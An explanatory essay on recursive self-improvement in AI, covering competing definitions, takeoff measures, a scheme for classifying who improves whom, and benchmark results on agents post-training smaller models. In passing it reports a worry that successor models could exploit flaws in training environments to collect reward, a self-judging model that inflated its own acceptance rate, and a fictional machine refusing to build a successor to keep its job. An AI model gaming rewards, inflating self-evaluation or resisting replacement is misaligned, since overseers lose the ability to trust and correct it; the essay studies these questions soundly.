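# Recursive self-improvement in AI: improving a weaker AI, improving oneself, and what each means for takeoff

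## What self-improvement and takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement means that an artificial intelligence helps to produce better artificial intelligence, which then helps more effectively in the next round. After decades as a hypothesis about machines nobody had built, it became a claim about particular companies in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that September that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Takeoff" refers to the transition that might follow, from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. How long that transition takes depends partly on the kind of improvement under way, which the phrase "AI is improving AI" does not specify.

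### How people build and improve a model

Systems such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Engineers start with random weights, give the model a passage with the continuation hidden, measure how far its prediction is from the real continuation, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use because it only continues the text it receives.

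Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and adjust the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even while the model is working. The scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model, can change without any training. A scaffold may let the model run programs, search through files and keep notes, and a model with a good scaffold can do harder tasks than the same model in a bare chat window. Editing a scaffold may take minutes, while changing the weights of a large model requires an expensive training run on many chips.

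AI research is the work of making the next model better. It starts with an idea, for example that a different rule for adjusting the weights might reach the same quality with less computation. Someone then has to write the code, in which a small mistake can spoil a run without any visible failure. The researcher next trains several small models with the old rule and several with the new one, and compares them. These experiments need computing power ("compute"), and a laboratory has a limited number of chips, which other projects also need. Finally, the researcher checks the result, because the gain may have been luck, may vanish in a larger model, or may come from tuning the new rule to the test used to measure it. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* lists similar human tasks: writing code, selecting architectures (the layout of the network), optimising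 hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and managing the clusters of chips.

AI can automate some of this work without changing the rest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists what he calls minor examples of partial automation: AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new systems, and run experiments to improve them step by step. None of these removes the need for the other ingredients. A model that writes an experiment's code in a minute saves the researcher the time of writing it, but if the experiment occupies the chips for three weeks, the researcher still has to wait three weeks for it to finish.

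### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
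4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is fairly secure. If humans managed to design the first such machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless their work is already near some limit. The fourth step needs another premise. As Ord points out, Good takes for granted that each system will build a successor that is also better at AI research. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise for this, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in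 Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Someone who thinks each further gain takes more effort than the last can accept Good's first three steps and still reject the explosion.

Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long each generation would take to build. The closest he came was an estimate of cost. If people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would yield an ultraintelligent one.

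Good's machine designs other machines, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself for his argument to work. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines. He mentions self-improvement only in an aside about a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Even there he was thinking of added hardware. A laboratory that uses its current model to help build a separate, stronger model is therefore closer to Good's picture than a program that edits its own code.

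It is still some way from that picture, because Good's first step requires a machine that is better than people at everything. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in a close "symbiotic" relationship, which describes AI research in 2026 better than the explosion does.

### How one phrase acquired several meanings

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a different machine in mind. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI who became the best-known advocate of the idea. In May 2000, his *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* announced a text on how to build "a self-improving or 'seed' AI", a metaphor for something small that grows by its own work. He later defined a seed AI, in a passage that Cunningham reproduces, as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. *Seed AI*, an entry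 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a general intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, so the improver and the thing it improves are the same program.

This usage came with a strict sense of "recursive". The LessWrong entry on recursive self-improvement reserves the term for a system that improves its own ability to make self-improvements. The entry classes human progress as self-improvement but not as recursive, because people have accumulated knowledge for some fifty thousand years, each generation building on the last, while the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed the same. Yudkowsky based his expectation of an abrupt takeoff on the strict sense, arguing that the process should "either flatline or blow up", while the economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to accumulate slowly.

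For years, writers pictured self-improvement as a program modifying itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed such software and its computational limits. But language models, the type of AI that eventually became powerful, fit this picture badly. Their ability is in their weights, and nobody can read through billions of numbers and correct them as a programmer corrects a line of code. The LessWrong entry lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder.

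By 2025 and 2026, much of the discussion had shifted from programs that edit themselves to laboratories that automate their own research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 definition that Cunningham quotes, described AI that could stand in for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies, and asked whether such systems would set off a runaway loop. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company said it had not reached that point. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding increase in the laboratories' own productivity.

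The wording loosened further in Scientific American, where Anthropic's "fully autonomously" became "with little human input". Ord deliberately uses the loosest definition of all. He counts cases where humans still do almost all of the work, an AI edits its own files, an AI builds a new system from scratch, or the gains soon taper off.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. It began years ago by Ord's definition, but had not happened as of June 2026 by Anthropic's. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, expressed a view similar to Ord's, telling Fortune that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

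Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, offers a condition that applies regardless of how autonomous a system is. Gains in the system must increase the capacity to produce further gains, and repeated optimisation alone does not establish that. A program could tune a model a thousand times without human involvement and be no better at tuning at the end than at the start. This condition matters more for takeoff than the degree of human involvement, because only a growing capacity to improve makes each round bigger or quicker than the one before. Wen finds that existing systems meet the condition in limited settings and that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

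### Two measures of takeoff

The research project AI Impacts describes "takeoff" as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It reports the durations that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. These categories are hard to apply because people don't agree on what marks the beginning or end of a takeoff.

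Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a sharper test in 2018. Takeoff is slow, or gradual, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which is far outside modern experience. In 2008, Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at roughly 15 years. The four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling starts. Without that requirement, every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles.

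A gradual takeoff in this sense need not feel gradual. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. With human output held at 1, the figures are these:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
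| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output nearly doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the small shortfall. The first one-year doubling follows immediately. Christiano's test classes this as gradual, although AI made up about 1% of the economy only four years before it matched human output. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from half of human output to twice human output. Total output has grown by only about half in the preceding years, so the test classes this as fast. In this simple economy, the threshold between gradual and fast is near a tripling of AI output per year.

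The other measure tracks progress in AI itself. In a 2025 article that Cunningham quotes, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe a "software intelligence explosion" as multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year through software advances alone. The measure is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in some earlier period. Takeoff is gradual if this ratio stays near one, and fast if it climbs to five or ten and keeps climbing.

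In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would earlier have in two, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The earlier period used for comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and the estimate covers well-specified tasks, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. Another baseline or kind of task could give a different ratio. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the speed-up. A company that buys many more chips may make two years' progress in one with little help from its models, so crediting AI with the speed-up requires separate evidence.

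The two measures can diverge because AI capability affects output, often after a delay. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives several reasons for the lag. Firms have to design products, test them and build factories before a new capability affects output. The first systems with a new ability tend to be too expensive for ordinary jobs. Regulation may hold back deployment, and rival powers may keep their best technology off the market. Under any of these conditions, a laboratory could make ten years of progress in one year while world output grew much as before.

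Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet on his reading of the data, world output was still following its ancient trend and did not pick up strongly until about 1850. New technologies like the steam engine and the electric dynamo may even lower output at first, while firms pay for the changeover, according to economic research that Matthew Barnett cited in a comment on the essay.

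Economic output could also surge while AI research kept to its old pace, if businesses everywhere finally put existing models to work. Christiano was not persuaded that the lag between AI progress and its economic effects would be long. According to Kokotajlo, he replied that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier goods, so companies could deploy each generation, and it could affect the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrives.

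The compression measure is more useful for judging a claim about a laboratory because it reflects what happens inside AI research. Christiano's test measures AI's effects on the world, and it may produce a result only after the important events are over.

### One headline, several loops

"AI now improves AI" could describe any of these four cases. A company trains a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one. An agent (a model that acts through a scaffold) edits that scaffold and keeps the edits that raise its test scores. A model writes most of the code for training its successor. An AI system finds a faster way to multiply matrices, so every later training run costs a little less.

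In the first case, the small model improves but the large one does not. In the second, the agent changes itself but not its weights. The model that writes the training code does not improve, and research speeds up only once its replacement takes over the job and does it better. The faster multiplication helps every model that uses it, but this may be a one-time gain. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. Answering either question requires specifying which system did the work, which system changed, and whether the changed system does the next round of work.

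## How to classify a loop by who improves whom

Any claim that AI is improving AI involves an improver, which does the work, and a target, which changes as a result. They may be the same system. Six questions identify them and establish what happened between them:

1. Which system does the work?
2. Which system changes: the improver itself, a copy of it, or another model?
3. Which is more capable at AI research, before the change and after it?
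4. What persists: an answer, a scaffold, weights or a research method?
5. Who chooses the changes, and who checks them?
6. Where does the result go?

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports a small experiment that is simple enough for us to answer all six questions about it. Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, asked an AI system, as any user could, to train the largest language model it could in its computing environment. He gave no real detail on how to proceed, and the system trained a small model from scratch without further help. When he asked it to improve that model, it tested a range of changes, apparently with some success, though the model still wasn't very good.

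The AI system trained a separate model, which remained far less capable than the system. The changes persisted as new weights. Conitzer decided that there should be a model and that it should get better, while the system chose and tested the changes. He used the result as an illustration in his article, and the system itself was no better afterwards.

### Why the answers can be hard to find

Claims about companies are harder to classify because it is less obvious where "the system" ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a whole research system made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models an entire AI research system instead of a single agent.

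Nearly all model training at a laboratory is self-improvement if the boundary goes around the whole laboratory, since the models are part of it, but almost none is if the boundary goes around one set of weights. Either boundary is legitimate, but switching between them makes the claim "this company is getting more productive" look like the claim "this model is rewriting itself". Whoever answers the first question should choose a boundary and keep it for the other five.

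Even within a single piece of software, the improver and the target may be different parts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by what produces the change. It labels SEAL "Self" because a model writes its own further training material. It labels GEPA "Teacher" because a separate optimiser reads records of an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's instructions. A third label, "Joint", covers cases where both contribute. These labels describe roles, so a Teacher need not be more capable than the agent it revises.

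That is why the third question is about relative ability. It specifies ability at AI research because a model can get much better at answering customers' questions without becoming more useful for building models. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) distinguish a better product from a better improver and describe a "swap test" for identifying a better improver. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Of the 114 studies they read, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of those compared the earlier and later procedures in this way. The answer to the third question is therefore unknown for many published systems.

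A loop exists only if changes persist from one round to the next. If a chatbot corrects a mistake in its reply and the conversation ends, the next round starts from the same place as the last. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a task-local correction, as opposed to a persistent change, such as new weights or a new tool, which affects later tasks. They also describe structural changes, which alter the improver, and criterion changes, which alter the evaluator or the definition of success. One study can involve several of these at once. They warn against reading too much into the labels, because an improver that can edit itself hasn't necessarily become a better one.

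The fifth question has two parts because choosing changes and checking them are different jobs, and a system that does both can approve changes that don't help. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model judged its own outputs and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

The last question is where the improved model goes. A laboratory may offer it to customers, give it to its own researchers, or use it in the next training run, and only some of these uses also improve the improver.

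### Four classes

If nothing outlasts the current task, there is no loop to classify. If something does, the classification depends on what the target was at the start. If the target began as the improver, a copy of the improver, or a system of equal ability, the improver is improving itself or its equal.

For any other target, the classification depends on how the two systems compare at AI research after the improvement. If the target is still no better than the improver, a stronger system has improved a weaker one. If the target is now better, a weaker system has helped build a stronger successor.

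Literal self-modification is a narrow part of self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns the mechanisms it thinks with. It needs its own class because Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff from this kind of change. Its strictest form is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), such a machine could rewrite any part of its own code if it could first prove the change beneficial.

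The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working coding agent named after the Gödel machine, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. It edits the program around a language model but not the model itself, so it counts as ordinary self-improvement.

| Class | Target compared with improver, at AI research | Example | Human involvement in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger improves weaker | Another model, no better than the improver at the end | An AI system trains Conitzer's small language model | Two requests from a user; the AI did the rest |
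| A system improves itself or its equal | The improver, a copy, or a system of equal ability at the start | The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own program | Researchers built the tests that decide which versions survive |
| Weaker helps build stronger successor | A new model that ends ahead of the improver | Claude helps Anthropic develop the next Claude | People supervise, and do much of the work themselves |
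| Literal self-modification | The improver, after redesigning how it thinks | The Gödel machine (theoretical) | None once it runs; a proof must approve each change |

The same skill can put an AI system in different classes, depending on its resources. Conitzer attributes the weakness of his small model to its size, which is limited by the computing power available to an ordinary user. He suggests that inside a company, where AI systems have far more chips and fewer restrictions, a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for a system to train a model more powerful than itself. His experiment doesn't show that this would work, and someone who sees an AI carry out every step of training may still not know which class the same behaviour would fall into at a laboratory.

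### Recording the human part

The last column is separate because human involvement varies within every class. Conitzer's AI system produced something weaker than itself with almost no help, while Claude works under supervision and contributes to models that surpass it. Ranking these two cases by autonomy would give the opposite order from ranking them by the capability of the resulting model.

A single word like "autonomous" also hides where people are involved. At an October 2026 event on AI safety, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The group soon found that it had to clarify whether the term applies when people still do some steps but AI does the others and so makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. It also had to clarify whether the term applies when AI does everything except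 supply the hardware and approve the proposed steps. A useful record should list separately who sets the goal, proposes changes, runs the experiments, checks the results, and controls the chips.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems into three grades by how their changes are checked. A system is "human-in-the-loop" if a person reviews each change. It is "human-on-the-loop" if automatic signals judge the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. It is a "closed loop" if it generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

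The term "closed loop" is confusing because "closed" can mean either that no human reviews the changes or that the gains return to the improver and raise its output in the next round. These properties are independent. People could review every change in a loop whose gains return, and a system could work unsupervised for months on a model that never helps it. The second meaning matters more for takeoff, so it is better to keep "closed loop" for that and describe human review in plain words.

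Formal approval may also be a weak check. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems in a familiar setting, people will find it harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for a change to an even more capable one. The label "a person approves each step" should therefore come with a note of what that person can check independently.

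Another approach is to imagine removing the people. Cunningham quotes three milestones that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2026 for any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", machines can just barely produce the sector's output with no humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. These milestones measure dependence better than a count of tasks does, because a person who does only 5% of the tasks may do the ones that everything else depends on. Their weakness is that nobody is likely to test them by actually removing the humans or the AIs.

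### Hard cases

A successor normally starts out weaker than its builder, because every new model starts from random weights, and ends up stronger. The current model might, for example, write and sort training texts for the next one. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI systems already help in this way. The old model is more capable for much of the training run, so the arrangement looks like a teacher with a student, but the new model may overtake it at some point.

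The class of a loop depends on how capable the new model is when it is finished. Until then, a stronger system is improving a weaker one, even if the developers expect the new model to surpass the old one. The point at which it does so also matters for oversight, because the old model is then setting tasks for a system more capable than itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen worries that a new generation might learn to exploit flaws in training environments that less capable AIs designed, collecting the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

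When two AIs improve each other, the classification depends on whether we count them as one system or two. If we count them as one, the system is improving itself even though neither AI modifies itself, just as two functions that call each other are recursive even though neither calls itself. If we count them separately, and A is better at AI research than B, then A's work on B is a case of a stronger system improving a weaker one. B's work on A belongs with cases where a weaker system helps produce a stronger one, although A already exists.

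Recording the two directions separately is useful because the process compounds only if A's changes make B better at improving A. If A only makes B better at translation, the next round of improvement is no more productive than the last. Hyperagents, a research system that Zhou and colleagues describe, comes close to having two systems that improve each other. It has one agent that performs tasks and another that proposes improvements, and both can be modified.

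An agent can edit its own scaffold while its model stays frozen. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, software researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change something outside the model but not the model itself. Zhou and colleagues define an agentic system as the model and its scaffold together, and the model can do little without the scaffold. On that definition, the agent is improving itself, though it would not be if only the weights counted. The record should say that only the changes to the scaffold persisted.

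It is less clear that such an agent falls short of literal self-modification. Lermen's example of literal self-modification is a model that finds its working memory too small for research and edits it directly. ACON, a method also in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, revises the guidelines an agent uses to compress its record of past steps, so that the details it needs later survive. The compressed record is a kind of working memory, and the guidelines are ordinary text that an AI can read and rewrite.

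Still, the reasoning happens in the weights, which ACON doesn't change, so an agent with a better memory file reasons with the same network as before. Scaffold editing therefore belongs in the broader class of self-improvement, though the boundary would be less clear if most of the reasoning came to happen in scaffolds.

In the fourth case, a laboratory uses a strong, unreleased model to train a cheaper one for sale, for instance by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. A stronger system has improved a weaker one, and the strong model may be no better than before. But the new product beats the company's previous one, so an observer who can see only the products will conclude that each generation is building a better one.

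The improved model has to be compared with the system that did the work, but outsiders may be unable to test that system. If the company won't say which model it was, its announcement doesn't support a claim about successors. If researchers later use the cheap product to run many more experiments, and those experiments improve the next strong model, that is a second round with its own improver and target.

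### What the published classifications separate

Most of the main published classifications divide cases by how the change works, how independent the AI is, or which part changes. None has a separate category for a strong system that trains a weaker one.

Lermen classifies loops by mechanism and wants to reserve "recursive self-improvement" for what Yudkowsky described in 2008, an AI rewriting the cognitive algorithm it runs on. He argues that current systems have no special insight into their own workings. One might notice that its memory is poor, but it wouldn't know how to fix it because it is a black box to itself. Such systems might automate research mostly by selecting data, tuning parameters and improving training environments, much as human researchers do.

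Classifying a loop by who improves whom separates an AI that understands what it is changing from one that works by trial and error. The difference affects the AI's goals as well as the speed of improvement. An AI that understood how its preferences were encoded might be able to preserve them through a redesign, whereas an AI that trains a successor has to work out how to give it the right goals.

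A drawback of Lermen's definition is that it puts everything else into one large category of automated research, which groups a small student model with a successor that surpasses its builder. Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, so a laboratory's claim could fail to meet his definition and still be very important. He also thinks automated researchers might eventually find architectures that are easier to understand, which would make literal self-modification possible.

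A similar distinction on LessWrong separates "easy" from "hard" self-improvement. In the easy kind, AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs. In the hard kind, an AI changes itself in some way beyond adjusting its weights, and the new version keeps exactly the same memories and goals while using computing power or data more efficiently. One reader objected that a new version of oneself sounds a lot like a successor, and the reply was that the difference lies in the continuity of memories and goals. That criterion is clear, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model's goals survived a redesign. A model like SEAL, which trains itself on material it wrote, fits neither category, because it hasn't replaced a research staff and it changes only its weights.

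A three-way split from the same forum fills part of that gap by distinguishing between improving the scaffold, improving the research process, and modifying a model's internals. It is useful mainly because it links each kind of improvement to its own obstacles. For example, better scaffolds mostly need engineering, while faster research may be limited by chips, ideas and tests. A commenter pointed out that these limits apply to scaffolds too, which weakens the boundary between the first two categories. The research category also covers any model that the research produces, whether it is weaker or stronger than the AI that helped.

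Other classifications go by how independently the AI works. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. Clark's "prosaic" and "maximalist" versions appear to match these two definitions, but the prosaic version concerns a whole laboratory, including its staff, while the maximalist one concerns a single AI. A laboratory could reach the prosaic version with any of the first three classes, even by training small, cheap models that speed up its experiments. Evidence for the prosaic version therefore doesn't show that the maximalist one is close.

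*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, offers a finer scale with five levels. It is dated 10 September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes the levels. At the lowest, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the highest, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves AI. The improvements must outlast a single task, and successor systems must inherit them.

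The scale is useful for showing which decisions have passed from people to machines, but less useful for predicting how capable the resulting model will be. An AI at the bottom level that follows instructions exactly could help build a model far better than itself, while an AI at the top level could refine its methods indefinitely and apply them only to models weaker than itself.

Chen, Wang and Qu classify systems on two axes. The first is human review, with the three grades described above. The second is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed are about systems whose outcomes people still audit. Few of the systems have no human review, and among these, Chen, Wang and Qu consider the most consequential to be those that rewrite their own definition of "better".

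They acknowledge two omissions. The grid takes the objective as given, so it can't show whether that objective is still the right one. It also classifies single improvements instead of following a system over time, which is the more serious omission for anyone interested in takeoff. If one system improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research method, it appears in three cells with nothing to connect them.

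Some stricter definitions require that connection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires a system to revise the mechanism by which it makes updates and then use the revised mechanism in later cycles. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats searches with fixed rules for proposing and selecting changes as precursors of recursive self-improvement. These definitions exclude a program that tunes a model a thousand times without getting better at tuning. But they may also exclude a laboratory whose models become better researchers while its procedures stay the same, even though the laboratory could speed up because more capable models are following those procedures.

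Ord's definition, by contrast, is deliberately loose and doesn't distinguish between the four classes. Its advantage is that researchers can study whether progress is speeding up without first settling how much autonomy is enough. But if a particular company's announcement meets the definition, that establishes only that AI played some part in improving AI, and all six questions still need to be answered.

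## Testing whether a stronger AI can improve a weaker one

When a strong model improves a weaker one, the improver already has abilities that the target lacks, so the claim starts out more plausible than one about self-improvement or successors. It can still be false. The improvement depends on five conditions, each with a fairly cheap check:

1. The target falls short of what its size and data allow. Compare it with the best model of the same size, or with the same base model after experts have trained it.
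2. The improver has an advantage that it can pass on, in the form of answers, graded data or training code. Mark a sample of its answers against known solutions, or time the code it writes.
3. The target can absorb that advantage. Train it on a tenth of the material, then on a fifth, and see whether its score on new questions keeps rising.
4. People can measure success cheaply and honestly. Score the unchanged target several times to learn how much the result varies by luck, and set aside a test that the improver never sees.
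5. The computing budget is large enough. Multiply the cost of one attempt, including its evaluation, by the number of attempts that the work will probably need.

A model may have little room to improve on a given task. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on their own attempts at tasks, over ten rounds. Both models became much better at ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, but their scores on SearchQA, a question-answering test, hardly changed. The paper attributes this to differences in how much learnable behaviour the tasks leave. A stronger teacher would have the same difficulty with a model that already did about as well as it could. A short trial can also miss room for improvement. On ScienceWorld, a third set of tasks, scores hovered around the baseline for several rounds before they rose.

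### How much of the gap the improver closes

Suppose a base model scores 10 on a test, and an agent trains it to score 25. Experts who trained the same base model reached 50, which serves as the reference score. The agent gained 15 of the 40 points between the base score and the reference score, so it closed 37.5% of the gap. In general, the share is the score after training minus the score before, divided by the reference score minus the score before. It can exceed 100%, because the agent's model can score higher than the experts' model.

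Researchers should measure the starting score as carefully as the final one. If the untrained model in this hypothetical case could have scored 20 with a few worked examples in its prompt, training added only 5 of a possible 30 points, or about 17%.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of comparison with real agents. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test to improve it on, one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip and ten hours. The agent could search the internet, but it had no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It had to return a trained version of the same model without using the test questions for training. The researchers paired four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations, and ran the leading agents three times on each.

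The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had trained averaged 51.1%. The agent therefore closed 36% of the gap, close to the invented example, but the share varied greatly from test to test. The last column here follows from the published scores:

| Test | Untrained base | Base with examples in prompt | Best agent | Official model | Share of gap closed |
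|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
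| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Most of the 61% in the science result could come from better formatting. Random guessing would score 25%, and the base model scored below that because it often failed to answer in the required format. The agent brought it up to roughly 25%. Rank and colleagues similarly expect the climb from 7.5% to about 30% on the whole benchmark to be fairly easy, since an agent can get there by teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly.

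The third column gives a stricter baseline, the base models' scores with examples in the prompt but no training. These averaged 18.1%, and from that baseline the agent closed only about 15% of the gap. On four of the seven tests, the untrained model with examples scored higher than the one the agent had trained, in some cases only slightly.

A run in *EvoMaster* (2026) shows how much the format of training examples can matter. An agent trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the same base models, for the science test, and the first version scored zero. After the agent revised the format, the model scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points, which is probably slightly better than guessing.

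Agents sometimes beat the official models. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. But the agent spent all ten hours on that one test, while Google built its version for many uses. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. This is true of the agent, which has to succeed at many separate jobs, but each model it produces needs to be good at only one.

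Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.52%, compared with 44.81% for the official version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.48%, closing 79% of the gap, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.77%, closing 65%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 36% above, which averages over four base models. Results are also still uneven across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official model on function calling by 93.5% to 84%, but scored under 14% on creative writing, where the official model scored 49%.

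Writing and running the training code no longer seems to be the main difficulty, according to *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026). In the 1,338 runs it examined, agents carried out an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per run. They reliably completed the process and improved on the base model in every test. One candidate for the main constraint is the agents' choice of method. Every agent that Rank and colleagues studied relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), and only the Claude agents added any reinforcement learning (training that favours successful attempts). The agents spent most of their effort adjusting data and settings within their initial method.

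### Why general strength doesn't settle the matter

Qwen3 Max is far more capable than a model with 4 billion parameters. Yet when Rank and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, the models it submitted averaged 7.4%, slightly worse than the untrained ones. Many of its runs ended early without producing usable weights. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in an open-source one. General capability is therefore not enough to improve a weaker model, because the improver must also be able to apply it to this task with the tools it has.

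Which model is better at improving others can also depend on the task. In its system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a task in which each model wrote a scaffold to help Haiku, a weaker model, with a text-based exercise. Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two, consistently did better, with a best score of 0.675 against 0.625 for Opus 4, though both fell short of the 0.9 that counted as success. Opus 4 did better on a task about speeding up training code. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a best score of 0.975 on the Haiku task, but its average was still below 0.9.

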